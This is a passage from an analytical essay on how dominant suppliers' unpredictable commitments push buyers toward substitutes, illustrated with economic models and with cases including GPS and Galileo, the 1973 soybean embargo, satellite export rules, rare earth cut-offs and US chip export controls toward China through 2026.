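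The hegemon can avoid this outcome by committing in advance to take only a fixed fraction of each firm's profit. In Proposition 5, if that fraction is above zero but small enough, the hegemon earns more than it would without the commitment, because countries keep using its network. Foreign countries also do better than they would by decoupling. Too large a fraction would drive them away. In the general version of the model, the hegemon should raise the fraction until the extra income just offsets what it loses as other countries defend themselves. Clayton and colleagues interpret bodies such as the World Trade Organization as commitments of this kind, which the dominant powers accepted partly in their own interest.

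Complete decoupling is an extreme result, as they acknowledge, and it depends on the hegemon taking everything above the firm's fallback. In the running example, a country would still build a substitute if the supplier always got only half of its maximum. A dependent country would pay 40 and keep 60, while a country with a substitute would pay 15 and keep 70 after the 15 cost of building. Building is worthwhile whenever the supplier's share of its leverage is above 15/50, or 30 percent.

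*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) uses a bargaining model in which the coercer wins a concession equal to half the difference between the political pressure a trade crisis puts on the target's government and the pressure it puts on the coercer's own. The target's public may regard giving in as shameful, which lets its government endure some shortage before it feels any pressure. If the coercer's exporters suffer enough, the coercer may have to make the concession instead. A supplier whose chipmakers would lose billions in sales may therefore have much less leverage than one would expect from its customer's losses alone.

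Clayton and colleagues also treat a government's early policies as "irreversible", since no country can build a financial system in the weeks after losing access to one. This assumption fits chip factories well, but it fits a second model provider less well, because a firm could add one after trouble had started. They also assume that the hegemon threatens individual firms, each too small to consider its effect on the country. Their follow-up, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), compares this with threatening governments. Threatening firms lets the hegemon exploit the gap between what compliance costs one firm and what it is worth to the hegemon, while threatening a government can reach firms that the hegemon has little direct power over.

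Two other features of the model matter more for the claim about unstable commitments. The model allows the hegemon to make a binding promise, so it leaves out the difficulty of being believed. It also leaves out volatile policy. Foreign governments know exactly what the hegemon will demand, and they leave because they are certain of it, so even a perfectly predictable hegemon would drive them out if it took everything. The theorem is good evidence that binding restraint is valuable to a dominant supplier, but it does not directly address erratic rules.

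### How much independence is enough

Even a small alternative can cost a supplier much of its leverage. Clayton and colleagues find that power rises disproportionately as a supplier approaches complete control of an input, so that controlling 95 percent gives far more power than controlling 85 percent. Suppose ω is the supplier's share of a country's foreign purchases of some input, and σ measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign versions of it. If the supplier cuts the country off, the cost of the remaining foreign options rises by a factor of

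(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)).

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) for financial services is 1.78, losing a supplier with 95 percent of the market multiplies their cost by about 47, and losing one with 85 percent multiplies it by about 11. Goods are easier to replace, and a σ of 6 gives multiples of only 1.8 and 1.5. The damage to the whole economy is smaller than these figures suggest, because firms can also turn to domestic suppliers and may spend little on the input.

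In their essay, Clayton and colleagues use Russia as their main example. After it seized Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones. They argue that this helps explain why the sweeping financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect, even though Russia had nothing like a full replacement for the Western system. They conclude that countries should find the few inputs where they are most exposed and diversify those, without retreating from trade in general.

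This reasoning is more convincing for AI models than for chips. The calculation holds prices fixed because each target country is assumed to be too small to affect them, so a rival with a tenth of the market can serve the country without charging more. But a rival chipmaker of that size may have no spare capacity, especially if several countries lose their main supplier at once and turn to the same rival. Any number of countries can copy a capable open-weight model, although each still needs chips to run it. If most of the loss in a supplier's leverage comes from the first small alternative, the US government may lose much of the bargaining power it gets from an American model developer while the developer's market share barely falls.

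### Hubs that can watch and exclude

Leverage can also come from a supplier's place in a network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, observe that networks such as banking and the internet tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because new participants join where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information about everyone who passes through, or to shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

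To use a network as leverage, a state needs suitable domestic laws as well as a hub on its territory. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could obtain data from SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers, and could also exclude a country from it. On the internet, American agencies collected vast amounts of information through companies such as AT&T, but in 2019 Washington had no legal means to make American e-commerce companies cut off other countries. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that Washington now has such means for AI models that run on the developer's own computers. Customers send these models documents and questions, so a foreign government might want its own model to avoid surveillance, even if it expected to keep its access.

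Farrell and Newman expect these powers to weaken with use, because states that fear becoming targets will try to insulate themselves or build other networks. They report that after the United States shut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE out of its supply chains in 2018, Beijing appears to have seriously reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Western threats to remove Russia from SWIFT prompted a similar response. Vladimir Putin said in 2014 that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

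Farrell and Newman think allies are more likely than adversaries to bring about rapid change in the networks that give the United States leverage. European countries rely far more heavily on these networks than China or Russia does, and they control some of the hubs or could credibly build their own. After Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, European officials began exploring ways to finance trade outside the American system, though Farrell and Newman expected little practical effect in the short term. It is hard for one state to leave a network by itself, since a payment system or software platform that nobody else uses is worth little. States stay until the costs exceed the benefits, and then several may leave together. A supplier that breaks its promises might therefore see no reaction for years and wrongly conclude that there will be none. Farrell and Newman don't predict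 precisely when states will leave, and their examples cannot show whether the targets reacted because power was used erratically or because it was used harshly.

### The case for keeping the other side guessing

Some policymakers regard unpredictability as an advantage. In spring 2025, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended President Trump's rapidly changing tariffs as "strategic uncertainty". He told reporters that certainty was "not necessarily a good thing in negotiating" (PBS, *Bessent defends Trump's 'strategic uncertainty'*). He said that with too much certainty, other countries would "play us in the negotiations" (Ma, *Scott Bessent says tariff uncertainty is a tactic*, 2025). Speaking to Congress, he asked whether the United States should simply tell the other side what it would accept (NOTUS, *Scott Bessent Pushes 'Strategic Uncertainty' to Defend Trump Tariffs*).

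Suppose the supplier in the running example would settle for 40. A dependent country that knew this would offer no more, but one that didn't might pay up to 80 to be safe, because it can't build a substitute during the talks and has no better fallback than 20. Hiding the minimum can therefore be worth up to 40 a year to the supplier until the country has an alternative.

However, Bessent was defending uncertainty about the terms of a deal. PBS also quotes him as saying that uncertainty would narrow as the administration announced agreements, and "then there will be certainty". The tactic works only if the other side believes the supplier will stop changing its terms once they have agreed. This is Pauly's point about assurances. A supplier can keep secret the minimum it would accept and still have a record of honouring what it signs, but it cannot easily build that record while reopening agreements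 to gain an advantage in the next round.

Clayton and colleagues make a broader reply in their essay. If other countries think a dominant power will use its position "unpredictably", they will adopt security policies of their own and leave its network faster. They state this in prose but do not derive it from their formal model. The running example can fill that gap by showing what happens when demands become erratic but stay the same on average.

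Suppose that instead of a steady 40, the supplier demands 10 in half of all years and 70 in the other half, without warning. A dependent country still pays 40 on average and keeps 60. A country with a substitute pays 10 in lenient years and caps its payment at 30 in harsh ones, for an average of 20. After the cost of the substitute, it keeps 100 − 20 − 15 = 65, so it is better off building one. Under the steady demand, building would have left it with only 55, so it would have stayed dependent. When the country builds, the supplier's average income falls from 40 to 20.

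The country in this calculation is risk-neutral. It builds a substitute because having one limits the worst demands and leaves it free to accept the mild ones, so wide swings make the substitute more valuable. Volatility alone therefore pushes it toward independence, with no increase in what the supplier takes on average. The substitute saves the country 10 a year against the steady demand and 20 against the erratic one, so the switch from steady to erratic terms changes the decision only if the substitute's cost lies between those figures. Under either set of terms, a country that could build for 5 would do so, and one that had to spend 25 would stay dependent and pay the supplier an average of 40.

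## Earlier cases: satellite navigation, satellites, rare earths and soybeans

The calculations so far use invented numbers and assume that buyers respond to doubt by choosing the option with the best calculated outcome. Older supply disputes allow a check, because enough years have passed to see whether doubt led a buyer to invest, whether the investment produced a working alternative, and whether the supplier then lost influence. In every case, though, buyers had other reasons to want their own supply, so the effect of doubt is hard to measure.

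### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and gives the rest of the world a civilian signal for free. Until 2000 it deliberately degraded that signal, a practice called selective availability, which limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. In 1996 it pledged to keep the civilian signal continuous and free. It stopped degrading the signal at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said this would let civilians fix their position up to ten times more accurately.

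Europe was already planning its own satellite navigation system. The European Commission's proposal, *Galileo* (1999), objected to leaving safety-critical navigation outside Europe's control. It warned that a near-monopolist could change the service or start charging for it, and that Europe might then find it "impossible to develop alternatives quickly". This is the hold-up argument, and it accounts for the time needed to build a substitute. The Commission had explored a joint system with the United States, but Washington would not share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons.

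*GPS versus Galileo*, an American study from the mid-2000s, points out that the United States had never cut off the GPS signal, or degraded it beyond the usual level, in a war or crisis. It left the signal alone during operations in Bosnia and Kosovo, and did not resume blurring it for Afghanistan or Iraq. The Europeans, who were US allies, still decided to spend €3.6 billion to duplicate a free service because they could be denied access to it. A Commission spokesman compared relying on GPS to using a parent's car, saying "there will come a day when it's not available".

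A better signal did not change Europe's plans. According to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000), one theory at the time was that Clinton's announcement was meant to make European officials reconsider Galileo. But the United States could still bring back the blurring at any moment. It gave up that option in September 2007, when it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. According to the US government web page *Selective Availability*, this made the 2000 decision permanent and removed a source of uncertainty for civilian users. Satellites that cannot blur the signal are a good commitment device, but the decision to buy them came eight years after the Commission's proposal, when Galileo was already under way.

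Fear of being denied GPS could hardly have justified the cost of Galileo by itself in 1999. The Commission expected the system to cost between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion to build and between €140 million and €205 million a year to run, or roughly €250 million to €350 million a year over twenty years, ignoring interest. If Europeans put the yearly chance of losing GPS at one in a hundred, Galileo would have needed to save them €25 billion to €35 billion in the year it happened to break even. The European market for GPS equipment was worth about $229 million in 1997, so the case for Galileo as insurance depended on how much Europe would later rely on satellite navigation.

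Europe had other motives. The Commission foresaw a world market of €40 billion by 2005 and wanted European firms to have a share. *GPS versus Galileo* also cites performance. GPS is less accurate at high latitudes, and a faulty satellite could mislead users for up to thirty minutes, whereas Galileo's designers aimed to warn them within about ten seconds. Prestige played a part too. According to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*, the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned Galileo and other space projects. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* traces European interest in an independent system back to the 1980s.

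China launched the first test satellite of BeiDou, its alternative to GPS, in 2000 (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*). BeiDou is weaker evidence of the effect of doubt about American commitments, because a military rival of the United States could expect to lose access to GPS in a war whatever Washington promised.

Galileo began providing services in 2016, and China completed BeiDou's global network in 2020. The United States had no sales to lose, because its GPS signal is free, and the European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* explains that one receiver can combine satellites from any of the systems. But the United States did lose the power to decide alone who can navigate by satellite. American officials cared about this, and in December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers about the risks for future NATO operations, according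 to AFP's *US Warns EU About Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). Washington still had considerable influence over Galileo's design. When the two sides settled Galileo's frequencies in 2004, a commentator in The Space Review called the deal "an almost total victory for the Bush administration".

The GPS case shows that a buyer may doubt a supplier with a good record if nothing binds that supplier to continue. It does not isolate the effect of volatility or denial, because the supply was reliable throughout and improved over time.

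### The 1973 soybean embargo

In 1973 the US government briefly banned soybean exports to hold down food prices at home, not because of a dispute with foreign buyers. Soybean prices had soared after the 1972 collapse of the Peruvian anchovy fishery, a leading source of protein for animal feed. According to Earth Policy Institute's *The Brazilian Dilemma*, the ban made Japan and European importers doubt that the United States was a reliable supplier, and they encouraged soybean production in Brazil and Argentina.

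Of these cases, the soybean embargo comes closest to isolating the effect of unpredictability. Customers could buy freely before the ban and again soon after it, so American policy became less predictable but hardly stricter on average.

Japan's largest response was PRODECER, a programme with Brazil to turn the Cerrado, a savannah in the Brazilian interior, into farmland. It started in 1979 and ran for about twenty years. *Transformed Brazil as a Large Agricultural Country*, from Japan's aid agency, JICA, puts the total cost at 68.4 billion yen (several hundred million dollars at the exchange rates of the time), which the two governments shared. In 2000 Brazil exported $4.1 billion of soybeans and soy products, a quarter of its agricultural exports by JICA's figures, and it has since become the world's leading source of soybeans.

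The embargo may not have caused much of this. According to JICA, Brazil began a settlement scheme in the Cerrado in 1973 and added a larger development programme and a research centre in 1975, before the Japanese money arrived. The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center's *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map* ranks the embargo fifth in its list of factors, just behind the work of Brazil's national research agency, which bred soybeans for the more even day lengths near the equator. Much of the early growth also took place in the temperate south, far from PRODECER's farms. High prices would have attracted growers even without the US export ban. The embargo probably did more to bring in foreign money for Brazil's expansion than to start the expansion.

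The United States reopened exports within months, but this could not undo Brazil's expansion. Once farmers had cleared the land and scientists had developed the seeds, Brazil could keep competing at little extra cost, like the finished substitute in the running example.

### American satellites under munitions rules

For most of the past fifty years, the United States has regulated commercial satellites as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). ITAR requires a State Department licence for exports, and it also covers foreign products that contain American parts. A European satellite with one American component could not go to China, even for launch on a Chinese rocket. In 1996 the government moved satellites to the Commerce Department's looser rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Soon afterwards a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite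 failed, and two American manufacturers allegedly helped the Chinese work out why this launch and an earlier one had failed. Congress responded by returning satellites to ITAR, a change that the US Department of Commerce dates to 15 March 1999. Satellites returned to the Commerce rules in November 2014.

In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space began marketing satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained nothing that needed an American arms licence. A Chinese rocket launched the first in April 2005. American companies blamed the rules for a steep fall in their share of the world market, but estimates of the fall vary widely. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) took its figures from a trade association, Breaking Defense took its from a think tank, and a writer in The Space Review gave a third set. A government study, the Bureau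 of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), found a smaller fall. Hoffner, who disputes this whole account, extended the comparison to 2013.

| Estimate | Earlier US share | Later US share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | 75% | 45% | The two years to late 2000 |
| The Space Review | 83% | 50% | Average before 1999, then some years later |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 63% | 41% | 1996–98 and 2002–05 |
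| Breaking Defense | About 70% | Under 30% | Up to 2008; all space commerce |
| Hoffner | 63% | 69% | 1996–98 and 2013 |

Estimates of lost sales differ as much. The Aerospace Industries Association, another trade body, claimed that American manufacturers lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). The government study estimated lost foreign sales at $2.35 billion for 2003 to 2006, about $0.6 billion a year, or 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales. It surveyed American companies, so it did not measure what European makers spent on replacing American parts.

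Hoffner mainly objects that the American share recovered while the munitions rules were still in force, and by 2013 was higher than ever. The fall coincided with the dot-com crash, when the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. The industry's figures also count revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 therefore came from satellites that customers had ordered under the earlier munitions rules. If the trade association's figure for 2000 counted revenue the same way, most of that drop came from orders placed before Congress acted.

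Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, dropped its ITAR-free satellite line by 2013. The State Department then found that the line's most profitable model had never been ITAR-free, because some American suppliers had failed to get licences for their parts.

The satellite case mostly shows the effect of denying access. China was the main market for ITAR-free satellites, and the ban on sending American parts there survived the 2014 reform. The article in The Space Review reported that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to American export rules since 1999. Responsibility for satellite exports also moved between departments three times in eighteen years, and another article in The Space Review counts three different divisions of authority before the 1999 change alone. These changes may have put off buyers with no interest in China, but the market-share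 figures cannot separate that effect from the strictness of the rules or from the crash.

### Japan and the rare earth cut-off of 2010

Rare earths are seventeen metals, some of them essential for the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. China does about 91 percent of the world's rare earth separation and refining (Sanderson 2026, *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*). In September 2010, after a collision involving a Chinese fishing boat in disputed waters, China temporarily stopped shipping rare earths to Japan, though it never acknowledged doing so.

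Japan's trade ministry assembled a package of a little over $1 billion to reduce the country's exposure, according to a New York Times article in Khaleej Times. Critics told the official who designed it that he was asking for far more than necessary. In 2011 JOGMEC, the state body that secures Japan's metals and energy, put $250 million into the Australian mining company Lynas through a joint venture with the trading house Sojitz. The government also began stockpiling rare earths.

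Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell slowly, from 85 percent of its rare earth imports in 2009 to 58 percent in 2020, according to Solís and Tagami's *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy*. The World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023) gives a similar fall, from 90 to 60 percent, and adds that Japan's consumption halved. Its figures imply that Japan's purchases from China fell by about two-thirds, more because Japan used less than because it changed suppliers.

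High prices are another possible explanation for part of this. Dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, rose from $91 a kilogram of oxide in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011, and manufacturers would have used less of it at that price whatever the cause. The case also involves both volatility and denial of supply. Supply resumed, as it had with soybeans, but Japan had reason to think that China had withheld it deliberately and might do so again.

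### China's controls of 2025

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths. Magnet exports fell sharply for two months, and some factories in the United States, Europe and Asia suspended production. China then issued licences, and its magnet exports for the year exceeded those of 2024. In October it announced much broader controls, which would have required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for some trade between other countries. China suspended the October controls for a year after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension ran out, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January. The April controls remain in force.

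Buyers have invested heavily since. Sanderson counts almost $3 billion in equity, loans and grants that the US government committed to rare earth companies in 2025 and 2026. Companies have announced, planned or started building up to 50,000 tonnes a year of American capacity for the main type of rare earth magnet, potentially by 2030. The United States had no such capacity before 2025. It now imports about 3,000 tonnes of these magnets a year, so companies will probably not build all of the proposed capacity.

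These investments cannot show whether buyers reacted more to the licensing requirements that China kept or to the wider controls that it keeps suspending for short periods. Some buyers had moved earlier, including General Motors, which signed a long-term contract for American-made magnets in 2023. Washington also had industrial and military reasons to want the factories. The controls raised prices outside China too, which would attract producers even if buyers expected no further cut-offs.

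China's leverage worked in the short run. Sanderson thinks the controls probably influenced Trump's decision to lower tariffs on Chinese goods. Any loss of influence will come later, if the new factories can compete.

### Why Japan's dependence on heavy rare earths persisted

The World Economic Forum article said in 2023 that Japan's lower dependence had arguably protected it from a second embargo. In January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan might respond to an attack on Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of dual-use goods that could strengthen Japan's military. As of July, China had sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium, another magnet metal, since the ban, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw material in the first half of the year, 82 percent less than before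 the restrictions, according to *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

China's share of Japan's rare earth imports had also risen again. It was about 76 percent in January 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure that Sanderson cites, and Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions* puts it at 80 percent. Maekawa and Inajima (2026), in *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports*, quote an analyst warning that monthly volumes fluctuate a lot. Even the lower shares of earlier years had understated Japan's dependence, because the average across all rare earths can fall while a country still has no other supplier for one of them.

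Japan's first large investment, in Lynas, produced light rare earths. Until 2025 there was very little commercial production of dysprosium and some other heavy rare earths outside China. Ores contain much less of them than of light rare earths, and separating the individual elements can take hundreds of chemical stages. JOGMEC put $12 million into a heavy rare earth project in Namibia in 2020 and about $134 million into Lynas's heavy rare earth expansion in 2023. Lynas began processing heavy rare earths in Malaysia only in 2025, fifteen years after the cut-off.

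Chinese policy also made it hard for foreign producers to profit. China raised its production quotas substantially in 2023 and 2024, which helped hold down prices and hurt projects elsewhere. Chinese magnet makers can reclaim a 13 percent tax when they export, so they pay less for raw materials than their foreign competitors do. China has also restricted exports of processing technology since at least 2002. As in the running example, a substitute can be worth more to a country than its maker can earn from it.

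Japan is now paying to close that gap. In March 2026 Lynas announced an agreement with JOGMEC and Sojitz for 5,000 tonnes a year of neodymium and praseodymium, the main light rare earths used in magnets, at no less than $110 a kilogram. Lynas also agreed to supply up to 75 percent of its heavy rare earth oxides to the Japanese market. The price floor protects Lynas if China floods the market again, but it covers only the light rare earths, which China's 2025 licensing rules did not restrict.

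## Chip export rules since 2022 and China's response

In the rare earth disputes, China was the supplier and its customers had to decide whether to pay for an alternative, but China is the customer for advanced AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's best AI chips, and for four years the US government has decided which of them Chinese companies may buy. Its rules have been strict on average and have changed often, so China's push for its own chips could be a response to either the strictness or the frequent changes.

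### Four years of American rules

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules, began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both its speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The rules also restricted the machines that make advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to avoid the licence requirement. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so both chips then needed a licence too.

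Nvidia then designed the H20. Its raw speed was too low for training large models, according to *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group. But its memory made it ideal for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Rhodium Group calls the Biden administration's approach "freeze-in-place". The limit on what China could buy stayed the same or fell while American companies moved on to better chips, so the gap would keep widening.

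The Diffusion Framework of January 2025 extended chip licensing to the whole world. It capped countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips each through 2027. It also put the weights (trained parameters) of some advanced models under export control. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would write a replacement, but it left the text in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that it has been unclear since then which parts still applied.

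The United States reversed its policy on the H20 faster. On 9 April 2025, the day it raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent, the government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the chip. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. On 14 July it announced that the White House had assured it of licences. BIS had still not published a rule to back up the April letter. Officials now said for the first time that the ban had always been a bargaining chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the government had traded the H20 for rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

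In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much faster chip. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips, made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States so that the government could charge a 25 percent tariff.

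The table shows how far the legal limit moved.

| Period | Best Nvidia AI chip on legal sale to China | Speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the October 2022 rules | A100 | 312 |
| Until October 2023 | H800 | 989 |
| Until April 2025 | H20 | 148 |
| April to July 2025 | None of this class | – |
| From July 2025 | H20 | 148 |
| From January 2026 | H200, for approved buyers | 989 |

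A Chinese planner would have seen the best available chip get 85 percent slower, disappear, come back and then regain its earlier speed between October 2023 and January 2026. Despite these swings, the limit mostly tightened. The H200 was already an old design when Washington released it, and by mid-2026 Nvidia's newest products were two generations ahead (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the controls as expanding "in fits and starts", with a clear long-term trend.

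### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through such "remote computing arrangements" in third countries (BIS, 2026).

Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS measures computing power in total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold is 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, as would about 300 of Nvidia's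 later Blackwell chips. BIS adds linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Framework, eighteen months after the government stopped defending it. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that chips sent there may end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also made "contestable" claims about whether earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers had been legal. Companies that relied on the old understanding may therefore face trouble over past deals.

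These five countries are in some ways a better test than China of the claim about unstable commitments, because they are not embargoed adversaries and could mostly get chips throughout. Their trouble has been unpredictability more than denial. In January 2025 they faced a cap on imports, which was dropped in May before it applied to them, and now their own companies need a licence again. But the rule is only weeks old, and it is too early to tell whether they will look for other suppliers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) raises the possibility that data centres with Chinese customers will turn to Nvidia's competitors.

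Direct sales to China have also stopped. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. According to AsiaOne, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

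American rules were only part of the reason so few of these chips reached China. In 2024 China's state planning agency issued energy-efficiency rules that technically barred data centres from installing the H20. Rhodium Group argued that such rules, even if never enforced, showed that the state meant to tilt the market toward Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

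When Washington approved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, Beijing restricted that chip too. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Zafar relays a report in The Information that Beijing was then considering loosening its own limit to allow about 200,000 H200s, less than half the number Chinese companies had requested. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, named Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek as likely buyers, and said companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Analysts told Feng that the plan would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

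By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington had allowed each company up to 100,000, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place to keep them, but it lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

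By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the quarter's $2.4 billion of sales included all 600,000, Nvidia would have charged about $4,000 for each, a small fraction of what such a chip costs. Perhaps Nvidia recorded many of the sales in other quarters, the buyers have not yet paid, or the two sources overstated the stockpile.

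### What Chinese chipmakers supply

In the first half of 2026 Nvidia still sold more AI chips in China than any other company, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head had 7 percent of the market, and Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 12 percent.

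| Supplier | Share of AI chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

The five Chinese companies in the table made 47 percent of the shipments, and IDC tracked six other Chinese suppliers, so the domestic total is probably about half. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts it above 50 percent. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, as saying that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though he may be counting a later period or measuring something other than units. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects those two companies to dominate, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's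 domestic market* reports analysts' predictions of a 90 percent domestic share.

Unit counts can mislead in both directions because they treat a cheap inference chip the same as the best chip on the market. Kessler's testimony implies that hardly any of the 678,000 Nvidia chips were H200s, so most must have been slower products, unless IDC counts chips that Washington does not know about or that Chinese companies use abroad.

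Some of the "domestic" chips also contained foreign parts. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei used two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, as fronts to buy logic dies, the main component of its Ascend chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in breach of US rules. In mid-2025, US government sources put Huawei's production capacity for the year at 200,000 chips, while estimates that included the Taiwanese dies put its output at 700,000 or more. IDC put shipments at more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone, which exceeds the lower estimate for the whole year. Either many of the chips Huawei shipped contained foreign parts, or the US government had underestimated its factories. If many contained foreign parts, some of Huawei's later growth could come from a stockpile that will run out.

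The best public comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chip quality is *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in April 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910C ran at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against roughly 2,500 trillion for an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Huawei made up for this by linking 384 Ascend chips into one system, which was about two-thirds faster in total than Nvidia's 72-chip system but used nearly four times the electricity. SemiAnalysis thought the extra electricity use mattered less in China, where power is plentiful. Both companies have since released newer chips.

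If Huawei's average chip in the first half of 2026 was no faster than the 910C, all 572,000 of them together had about three-quarters of the raw speed of the H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, which Beijing is turning away. Beijing must put a high value on not depending on American chips if it leaves that much computing power in warehouses during a shortage.

### Whose decision it was

Chinese companies would have bought far more American chips if their government had let them. They requested more than Beijing considered allowing, which suggests that the state wanted independence more than they did. This fits the middle range of the worked example, where the country gains from a substitute that no independent maker will build without state help.

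However, the requests are imperfect evidence of what the companies wanted. Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, and those who expect American policy to change again have a reason to stock up now. A company could therefore place a large order for H200s while seriously doubting future supply.

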